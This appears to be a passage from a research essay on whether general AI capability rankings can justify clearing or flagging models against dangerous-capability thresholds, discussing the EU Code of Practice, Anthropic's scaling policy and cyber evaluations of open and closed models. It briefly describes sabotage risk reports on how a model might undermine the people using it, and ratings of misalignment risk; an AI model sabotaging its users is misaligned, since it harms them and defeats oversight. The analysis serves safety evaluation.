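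As with benchmarks, the wide range of models raises the correlation. If the leading models were spread only a quarter as widely as the whole panel, with the same amount of noise, the correlation among them would be about 0.55.

*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) scored AI models on how consistently they picked the same winner when judging other models. These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings overall, but only 0.12 among the strongest group of judges.

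The ECI and Arena rank some of the strongest recent models differently. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 on the ECI, but in November Opus 5.5 led on Arena by 1,507 points to 1,502. That is practically a tie, since a 5-point lead means winning 50.7% of votes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about level with both at 1,503 points, even though Epoch AI puts it at about 156 on the ECI, 18 points below Fable 5.2. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top fifteen, although GPT-6 Astra had been in the text ranking since September and was near the top of the ECI.

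Fable 5.2 is 18 ECI points ahead of Opus 4.6, but Arena's ratings imply an even contest between them. A gap that size used to correspond to a much larger difference on Arena. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one of its time, or about 94 points behind on Arena's scale. The two figures come from slightly different sets of papers, but they imply roughly nine Arena points for each ECI point. At that rate, Fable 5.2 would lead Opus 4.6 by about 165 Arena points and win 72% of votes.

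The most likely explanation is that both models already answer most everyday prompts well, as Mowshowitz's view of Fable 5.2 would suggest. Arena also reports that expert-level prompts separate models more sharply than its ordinary "hard" prompts do. Expert-level prompts made up only 5.5% of the total when Arena introduced a separate ranking for them in November 2025. Style control and differences in tone may also contribute.

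Arena's ratings and the ECI both give the right order for models as different as GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. Among the leading models of late 2026, a buyer who wants pleasant everyday conversation has good reason to follow Arena's ratings, even where the ECI ranks the models in the opposite order. For long technical tasks, benchmarks of that kind of work are a better guide.

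## What an agreed ranking implies about a danger threshold

Someone buying a model needs to know which one is better for the job, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, which doesn't require comparing it with other models. Rankings still influence this decision because general scores are easy to get, while tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive. If evaluators have already tested one model for danger, a developer may be tempted to use its result for models ranked near it instead of testing them.

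Let *d*(A) be model A's level of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and let *t* be the threshold. Suppose evaluators have tested another model, B, and judged it correctly. If they cleared B, *d*(B) is below *t*.

*Clearing by rank* goes like this:

1. Evaluators cleared B, so *d*(B) < *t*.
2. A ranks no higher than B.
3. For these two models, the dangerous ability follows the ranking, so *d*(A) ≤ *d*(B).
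4. Therefore *d*(A) < *t*, and A is clear too.

*Raising the alarm by rank* runs the other way:

1. B has crossed the threshold, so *d*(B) ≥ *t*.
2. A ranks higher than B.
3. For these two models, the dangerous ability follows the ranking, so *d*(A) ≥ *d*(B).
4. Therefore *d*(A) ≥ *t*, and A has crossed it too.

Both arguments are valid, but people tend to leave out the premise that the dangerous ability follows the ranking. Even that premise doesn't help when evaluators have cleared B but A ranks *above* it. It then implies only that *d*(A) is at least *d*(B), so *d*(A) could be below or above the threshold *t*. If *d*(B) is 40 and *t* is 50, for example, *d*(A) could be 41 or 90.

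To conclude from a ranking that model B is at least as dangerous as model A, we also need to know how the two compare at the dangerous ability. If B is at least as good as A at everything the danger depends on, A can't be the more dangerous of the two, however those abilities combine. A higher rank on an index doesn't guarantee this. A could rank below B because it is worse at maths, writing and law, yet be better at finding flaws in software. Agreement among ten indexes doesn't guarantee it either, since all ten may give hacking little weight.

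### How often the lower-ranked model is the more dangerous one

Suppose an index correlates at 0.9 with the dangerous ability. Measure both in standard deviations across a wide range of models, and assume both are normally distributed. If *x* is a model's index score,

*d* = 0.9*x* + *e*

where *e* is the part of the dangerous ability that the index misses. Its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. Assume also that *e* is independent from one model to the next.

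Let A score 0.3 standard deviations below B, which evaluators have cleared. On average, A's dangerous ability is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 lower. But the difference between the two models' values of *e* has a standard deviation of 0.44 × √2 ≈ 0.62, more than twice as much. The chance that A has more of the dangerous ability than B is therefore

P(*Z* > 0.27 / 0.62) ≈ 0.33

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The lower-ranked model is the more dangerous one about a third of the time. Other gaps and correlations give these chances:

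| A's distance below B on the index | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 42% | 33% | 7% |
| 1 standard deviation | 24% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 2 standard deviations | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the chance doesn't fall to 5% until the gap reaches 1.13 standard deviations, about the average gap between two models picked at random. A correlation of 0.9 is realistic, since knowledge that could help make biological weapons had a rank correlation of 0.88 with general capability in Ren and colleagues' 2024 data.

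A may have more of the ability than B and still be below the threshold, since B may have been well below it. In the 0.3 example, A exceeds B by more than a tenth of a standard deviation 27% of the time, but by more than a full standard deviation only 2% of the time. The risk in clearing A therefore depends heavily on how far B was below the threshold, which a verdict of "cleared" doesn't include.

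The 33% chance that A exceeds B assumes independence, and the true chance could be higher or lower. Two models from one developer probably share some strengths and weaknesses. If their values of *e* correlate at 0.5, the chance falls to 27%. It rises if A's developer has trained it specially for security work. It also rises a little because B passed the evaluators' test, and a model that passes is more likely than average to be weak at the dangerous ability for its rank.

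Rank is exactly as unreliable for judging a model dangerous as for judging it safe. A model 0.3 standard deviations above one that has crossed the threshold will have less of the dangerous ability than that model a third of the time. Wrongly judging a model dangerous usually does less harm, though, because the developer ends up with safeguards it didn't need.

### Why order doesn't give the distance to a threshold

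Suppose model A ranks above model B, and B is known to be below the danger threshold. A is also below the threshold if the distance from B to A is smaller than the distance from B to the threshold, but a ranking doesn't give either distance. The threshold isn't a model, so it has no place in the ranking until someone finds out which models fall on each side of it.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that an index doesn't supply the distances between models, because no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of capability. Claims about distance would need almost lawlike links from a test score to the ability being tested, and from that ability to whatever people care about. The essay concedes that claims about order can hold with looser links, because a model with a higher score is probably better as long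 as the correlations are positive.

A test that correlates with general capability may not correlate positively with a dangerous ability, even if general capability does. If both of those correlations are 0.5, the correlation between the test and the dangerous ability can be as low as −0.5. It is certain to be positive only if the squares of the first two correlations add up to more than 1. Even when a higher-ranked model is "probably better", that can mean a two in three chance, which may be enough for choosing a model to buy but is weak support for skipping a safety test.

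The essay's argument about distance rests largely on the *link function*, the curve that converts benchmark scores into units of capability. The data give little indication of whether the ECI's S-shaped curve is the right one. Ho and colleagues compared it with a straight line cut off at both ends, and the two fit almost equally well, with R-squared values of 0.864 and 0.868.

The essay calls this a relatively minor problem. The choice of curve changes the gaps between particular models but not the broad picture, and replacing ECI scores with plain ranks gives a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. However, the gaps are what matter for a threshold, because people can already tell without an index that a model from 2023 is further from it than one from 2026.

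The more serious objection is that the ECI assumes the same curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching it. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models were built for. The essay suggests that these changes could account for the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024, but describes the evidence as far from conclusive. That evidence fits equally well with a real acceleration that the ECI measured correctly.

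METR's time horizons look more promising, because minutes have a true zero and equal units. On the 50% measure, the horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that upgrade would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If the danger threshold were 2,000 minutes, the upgrade would have covered 25% of the distance from Opus 4.5 to the threshold when measured in minutes, but 47% when measured in doublings. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who assumes steady progress in minutes will expect AI to cross the threshold much later than one who assumes steady progress in doublings.

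Even a perfect scale of general ability might not help set a danger threshold, because danger can rise very unevenly with ability. Suppose a break-in requires 20 steps in a row, and four successive models succeed at each step 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. Their chances of completing the whole break-in are 1%, 4%, 12% and 36%. If the threshold is a one-in-four chance, the first two improvements give little warning that the third, which is the same size, will take the models well past it.

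Thresholds can still be meaningful. According to the essay, schools mostly use exam marks to rank pupils or to pass and fail them, which doesn't require equal units. A threshold for hacking can work in the same way if evaluators set it on a test of hacking. People can also compare some distances without a proper scale. In the essay's example, the United States and North Korea clearly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. An expert might likewise be sure that A is only slightly better than B at hacking and that both are far below the threshold. That judgement could be enough to clear A, but it would come from the expert's knowledge of hacking rather than from the general ranking.

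### How far open models trail closed ones

The most closely watched gap in AI is between *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and closed ones, which people can use only through their developers' services. The order is not in dispute, as the best closed models are ahead. The size of the gap varies a good deal with what is measured:

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
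|---|---|
| General scores, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| ECI, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three-month figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Mantell and Stewart reported that result in October, before Kimi's weights were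 public.

Those two figures therefore differ in model, index and date as well as subject. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap, an average of four months or 8 ECI points, is a fairer comparison with its cybersecurity figure, though the estimate is some months older. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests individual models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to break into. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi is thus level with the best closed models of September on general scores, but with those of June on breaking into networks.

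Clearing a model because it ranks below one already cleared can fail in practice. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October, Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 scored 53. If evaluators had cleared Kimi for cybersecurity, a rule based on that index would have cleared Fable 5.1 as well. But Fable 5.1 belongs to a later generation of closed models than the one Kimi matched on the ranges, so it may well be better at hacking, leaving safeguards aside. Clearing a closed model because it ranks below an open one looks especially risky, since open models seem to be weaker at hacking than their general scores suggest.

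How far open models lag also varies within cybersecurity. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, performed like a model from February on narrow tasks and like one from the previous November on long cyber ranges. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers of open models have trained more heavily on material resembling the public tests.

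Months are a poor measure of how far one model trails another. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The lags in Raschka's figures aren't proportional to the gaps in points, either. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 14 points below Kimi and was 84 days further behind. Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 31 points, more than twice as much, but by only 93 days.

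Measuring the gap between closed and open models in months is useful for one purpose, which is estimating when an ability will be available without safeguards. AISI uses the gap this way because anyone can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and nobody can recall the model. If a closed model crossed a cybersecurity threshold in June, someone relying on the three-month general gap would expect an open equivalent in September, and someone relying on the October cybersecurity figure would expect it in December or January. Kimi's weights came out about five months after the June model it matched. The general gap would have given too early a date, which is safer than one that is too late.

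### Acting on order, or defining the danger first

There is a good case for relying on an agreed ranking when it only triggers a test. One such rule is to test any model that ranks above every model cleared so far. No existing clearance covers a model ranked that high, so evaluators can apply the rule without defining capability or knowing the new model's level. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test.

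Its weakness is that it exempts every model that ranks no higher than a cleared one, including models that are better at the dangerous task. A more cautious rule would exempt a model only if some cleared model does at least as well on every relevant test, but it would exempt fewer models. In the earlier example of ten tests that all correlate at 0.7, a model with a lower average than a given cleared model would qualify by comparison with it only about 35% of the time. Having more cleared models to compare it with would raise its chance of being exempt.

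Someone who wants a definition first seems right to object that the cautious rule already depends on one, because somebody has to decide which tests are relevant. The premise that B was cleared also depends on one, since the evaluators must have had some idea of what would count as dangerous. Agreement about general capability, however wide, can't provide that definition. But evaluators only have to define one danger, such as the ability to break into a defended network, and can leave "capable" undefined.

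*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly advises readers to "deflate to specifics" when a question about AI is hard. It suggests judging whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk by looking at security incidents, insurance premiums, catalogued software flaws and tests of hacking, among other things. Each is an imperfect guide, and people will still disagree about how to weigh them. But evidence can settle whether a model can break into a particular kind of network.

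### Agreement on cases and agreement on principles

Lawyers have long agreed on results without agreeing on reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in legal disputes settle on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this promotes social stability and lets people with very different views show one another respect.

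Two judges might agree, for example, that the police needed a warrant to search a house. One wants to protect the owner's property and the other wants to protect the owner's privacy, but they don't have to settle which matters more, because entering the house violates both. Suppose the police then point a heat-sensing camera at a house from the street. They haven't entered the property, but the camera may reveal what people are doing inside. The earlier agreement doesn't decide this case, so the judges have to argue about the reasons they had set aside.

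An agreed ranking of AI models is a collection of such settled cases. It works well as long as new models resemble the old ones, with all the relevant abilities rising together. Two evaluators might disagree about whether the real danger in cybersecurity is finding unknown software flaws or carrying out a complete break-in. If every model that is better at one is also better at the other, the evaluators will rank the models identically and may never notice that they disagree.

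Evaluators who define danger differently might disagree about where to rank GLM-5.3. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security problems, but did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. Zhipu also used it to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. An evaluator who worries mainly about models finding flaws could reasonably treat GLM-5.3 as more dangerous than Fable 5, while one who worries about complete break-ins might first want to see how it does on a cyber range.

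Sunstein's remedy can still work here. The evaluators could drop the phrase "dangerous cyber capability" and set two thresholds, one for finding flaws and one for break-ins, each with its own safeguards. They could then agree about GLM-5.3 without agreeing on which danger is worse.

The remedy is harder to apply when there is only one decision to make. A developer can't publish a model's weights for one ability and withhold them for another. The evaluators could agree to block publication if a model crosses either threshold, which again avoids the question of principle. But the ability to find flaws also helps the people who repair them, so blocking a model for that reason alone would deprive them of a useful tool. An evaluator who thinks break-ins are the only serious danger has little reason to accept that loss, so the two evaluators will have to argue about what the threshold is for.

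## Safety rules that compare a new model with earlier ones

Regulators and developers compare new models with earlier ones to decide how much safety work each needs. Some rules require extra work when a model outperforms its predecessors, and others exempt a model that is no better than one already assessed. Both kinds of rule depend on how closely dangerous abilities track the ranking used.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones on a few short benchmarks takes far less time, staff and computing power than testing it directly for a serious risk. For most evaluations of such a risk, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days, specialist staff and plenty of computing power in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Comparisons also avoid some arguments, because people who disagree about whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon can still agree that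 it scored lower than last year's model. Direct tests also become less useful as models master them. Anthropic once used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were too weak to speed up AI research dangerously, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had beaten the best human results on all but two of those tasks.

### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that comes with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the definition depends on how a model ranks against others. Suppose a model could help people make a biological weapon, and two years later its rivals have overtaken it at everything. The model would be as dangerous as before, but the definition alone would no longer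 cover it, because it would no longer match the most advanced models.

A threshold based on a fixed amount of computing avoids this problem. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) currently count as posing a systemic risk. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above that threshold. A count of operations is harder to dispute than most figures in AI. It has a true zero and equal units, and developers can estimate it before training begins.

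As a measure of danger, though, the count is at best a rough ranking. The rule rests on the assumptions that more computing makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Better algorithms weaken the first assumption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match the capability of a 2024 model exactly at the EU's threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for the rule to cover the new model.

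Anthropic used to track *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Its October 2024 policy required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made following the main training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In the policy's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase would then take between seven and eight months, so the six-month limit would usually come first.

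This trigger assumed that an assessment still holds for a slightly more advanced model. An ability that rises steeply, such as completing a long break-in, could break that assumption within a single fourfold step. Anthropic's first policy had tried to guard against this with a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger threshold. The buffer was a claim about how far models were from the threshold, and Anthropic dropped it in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

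### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The European Commission has since confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The developer xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not listed.

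The safety chapter lifts several duties from a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant short benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
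- No known difference between the models, for instance in design, behaviour or safeguards, could foreseeably make the new one materially riskier.

The comparison affects these duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model with systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators | Yes, unless the developer can't find qualified ones | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | No |
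| A new report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| A public summary of the safety report | Where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

The developer still has to assess the model itself, keep its risks acceptable and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

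The second condition tests for dominance, so this rule is better than clearing a model by its place on a general index. The third condition covers risks that scores don't show. However, the developer chooses the benchmarks, so the result depends on what the developer considers relevant.

The requirement that a new model score no higher than the reference model on all benchmarks is hard to meet when scores are noisy. Suppose the two models are equally capable and are tested on ten benchmarks, each with its own random error. If the developer allows no margin, the new model scores no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Allowing a margin of two standard errors on each benchmark raises the chance to 79%, but a model that is really one standard error better on every benchmark would then pass 18% of the time. Samwald and colleagues also require a wide safety margin where measurements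 are uncertain, which makes the exemption harder to get. They don't specify how wide either margin should be.

Small increases could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model could score one point above its reference and then become the reference for the next, ten releases could add ten points without any single step seeming important. A reference model must have completed a full assessment, but it isn't clear whether a model that skipped outside testing qualifies. It is safer to read the rule as excluding such models, so that every new model is compared with one that outsiders have tested.

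Even that wouldn't guarantee that the reference model had been tested, because any model on the EU market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference without an assessment under the Code. The developer needs only to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Saying that evaluators cleared such a model may mean only that nobody has found a serious problem with it. That is tolerable evidence for a model the public has used for more than a year, but would be much weaker for one that few people had used.

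The exemption's greatest weakness is that it removes the checks most likely to reveal a mistaken comparison. Outside evaluators might notice an ability that the short benchmarks missed, but a developer that relies on the comparison doesn't have to hire them. The third condition covers only *known* differences, so a developer that investigates less will have fewer to report. CSET objected that the limits on publication reduce public scrutiny. These limits also make it hard for the public to tell how often developers use the exemption, because exempt models need no public summary.

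If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped. That is a long time in 2026, given that Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks.

### Models not worth stealing

The Code also exempts developers from its security measures against theft for any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free.

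That argument works if the free model is at least as good at everything a thief might want. The Code doesn't state whether "inferior" means inferior at everything or only overall. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so a developer who relied on that index could treat Fable 5.1 as exempt. But Kimi seems weaker at hacking than its general score suggests, and a thief who wanted help with hacking might still prefer Fable 5.1.

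### Anthropic's comparisons with its own models

Anthropic has also used comparisons to decide when a model needs a closer look. Its policy in early 2026 required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a *sabotage risk report* for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". These reports examine how a model might undermine the people using it, and Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6.

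This promise replaced a difficult judgement of how capable a model was with an easier judgement of whether it was more capable than earlier ones. That was sensible because wrongly ranking a new model higher would only have led to an unnecessary report. But the promise didn't specify a ranking or a figure for "clearly", so it was easier to dispute than a count of operations. The risk of sabotage also depends on what a model is inclined to do and what it has access to, and changes in either can make a model riskier without raising its rank.

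In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Comparing the new models' capabilities with those of earlier models would not have led to this change.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a separate risk analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, the comparison is based on risk. The analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed.

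The public trigger misses a model that ranks lower but is better at something dangerous. The internal trigger addresses risk directly, but Anthropic has to know a good deal about a model's risk before it can tell whether an analysis is due. The policy also requires a general risk report every three to six months that covers all publicly available models, so a model missed by the public trigger is analyzed later rather than skipped. Anthropic has also tested models that didn't set records.

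In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that the risk of catastrophe from releasing it remained low given current safeguards. A month later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 made the same comparison with Anthropic's stronger models. It also rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The choice of reference model therefore matters, because Sonnet 5 was nothing new compared with Mythos Preview but carried more risk than the older Sonnet models it might replace.

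### A record score and a lower danger

In the case of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic declined to follow its own ranking. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was the highest score Anthropic had recorded, but Claude Mythos 5 had 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), so the two models were practically tied. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 was also level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead.

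Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 at helping to develop new biological weapons. Part of the evidence came from a harmless exercise with a budget of $10,000. Each model had 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different effort settings. In one, it dropped the requirement to avoid the second protein and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it got stuck checking its own work and produced nothing.

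Anthropic was right to look beyond the scores, but three runs are weak evidence. The failures may also show Opus 5's typical performance rather than its best. A determined attacker could interrupt a model that was checking itself endlessly and tell it to move on. If that were enough to fix the problem, Opus 5 might be as dangerous as Mythos 5.

### Has progress doubled its speed?

Anthropic's most ambitious comparison concerns the speed of progress. Its policy calls for much stronger protections once AI can replace all of the company's research staff, or once AI progress accelerates dramatically because AI is doing the research. The second condition requires "double the rate of progress" in general capability, measured against the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automated research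 must also plausibly account for a large part of the doubling.

To look for such a change, Anthropic introduced the AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. The index covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The method has four steps:

1. Give every model a score, and keep the best-scoring configuration of each.
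2. Drop Anthropic models that did not advance the company's frontier.
3. Choose a breakpoint and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. That range includes 2, so the choice of breakpoint alone could determine whether the pace seemed to have doubled.

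The result also depends heavily on the newest score. Suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining one point a month, and the latest came four months after its predecessor and scored eight points higher, giving a ratio of 2. An error of four points, about what the interval for Mythos 5 allows, would put the real gain anywhere from four to twelve points and the real ratio anywhere from 1 to 3. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic found the ratio fairly stable when it left out groups of benchmarks or models, but named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

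More precise scores wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that a ratio of slopes needs an interval scale. For three models with scores *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃, released at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the ratio is

*R* = [(*C*₃ − *C*₂)/(*t*₃ − *t*₂)] / [(*C*₂ − *C*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)]

If scores a year apart are 130, 140 and 160, the gains are 10 and 20, so *R* is 2. The AECI's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect *R*, because adding a constant to every score changes neither gain, and multiplying every score by the same number changes both gains by the same factor. Stretching only part of the scale does affect *R*. If two points above 140 represent only as much ability as one point below it, the corrected scores are 130, 140 and 150. The models stay in the same order, but *R* falls to 1, which means there was no acceleration.

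As with Epoch's own index, the choice between these scales depends on the assumed curve relating ability to score. That curve is least certain at the top, where few benchmarks are available to check it.

The policy also gives an example of doubled progress in effective compute. It treats a ninefold yearly increase as normal, so twice the progress is an 81-fold increase. That would double the slope of AECI scores only if the scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Otherwise, progress could double on one scale but not the other.

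### Why Anthropic discounted the bend

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its speed.

The first is that human researchers made the advances that Anthropic could identify. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. This is the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances confidential. It did give external reviewers more information. The researchers may also have underestimated how much AI helped them.

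The second is that progress up to Mythos Preview could reflect only the help of earlier models, so it isn't evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research. That is correct but not very reassuring, because it means the test can detect a dangerous acceleration only after it has begun.

The third reason comes from a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up by much less than productivity does, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the fourfold gain speeds it up by about 30%. That is well below the threshold, but it depends on people's estimates of their own productivity and on an uncertain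 formula.

Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or less independent than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Together these reasons make a doubling caused by AI unlikely, and none of them depends on the AECI. The index usefully showed the bend, but Anthropic had to explain it with other evidence. Anthropic's main reason for thinking Mythos Preview was below the threshold was also a direct judgement that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers.

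Under the July update to the policy, the shape of the curve matters more. Anthropic will no longer consider the threshold crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would be without AI, but overall progress stays constant or slows because of other factors. An acceleration therefore has to appear in overall progress, where it is hard to distinguish from a stretch in the scale used to measure it.

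### Adding a test of harmful behaviour

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) recommends a *dual trigger* to avoid relying too much on general capability. Regulators would classify models by both their general capability and their results on safety benchmarks, because a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and a less capable one may still help with a cyberattack. The study is an outside expert's advice, not the Commission's position.

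Because safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren suggests testing in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take a cheap set of capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models with low capability and no warning signs would usually be exempt from further testing. The rest, and any model intended for a sensitive field like medicine, would then take targeted tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

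How many dangerous models the first stage missed would depend on how closely dangerous abilities track general capability. Suppose the top 20% of models on capability benchmarks go on to the second stage, and the concern is the 5% that are strongest in some dangerous ability. If benchmark scores and that ability are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the first stage misses only about 2% of the models of concern. This is a good argument for screening with general benchmarks, because a general ranking can order similar models poorly and still catch nearly all the extreme ones. If the correlation is only 0.7, however, the first stage misses about 21%.

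The proposal could also miss some of the models it is most meant to catch. A small model trained specially for hacking, the kind Vanschoren warns about, could score low on general capability and show no signs of manipulation or loss of control. It would then never reach the cybersecurity tests unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. Adding a short hacking test and a short biology test to the first stage would fix much of this problem with little extra work.

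## Evidence that places a model above or below a fixed threshold

General scores can show which models need a closer look, but deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold requires knowing where the threshold lies. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that every member firm's safety framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating the thresholds can be challenging.

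The table below gives some of the main definitions. Anthropic's wording comes from its July 2026 policy. OpenAI's wording for its "Critical" level comes from its *Path to Astra* (2026), while the definition of its lower level, "High", follows the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*, and the example comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

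| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | Replace the "scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | How often a team using the model must succeed |
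| Anthropic, automated AI research | "Fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost | Which work counts, and how good it must be |
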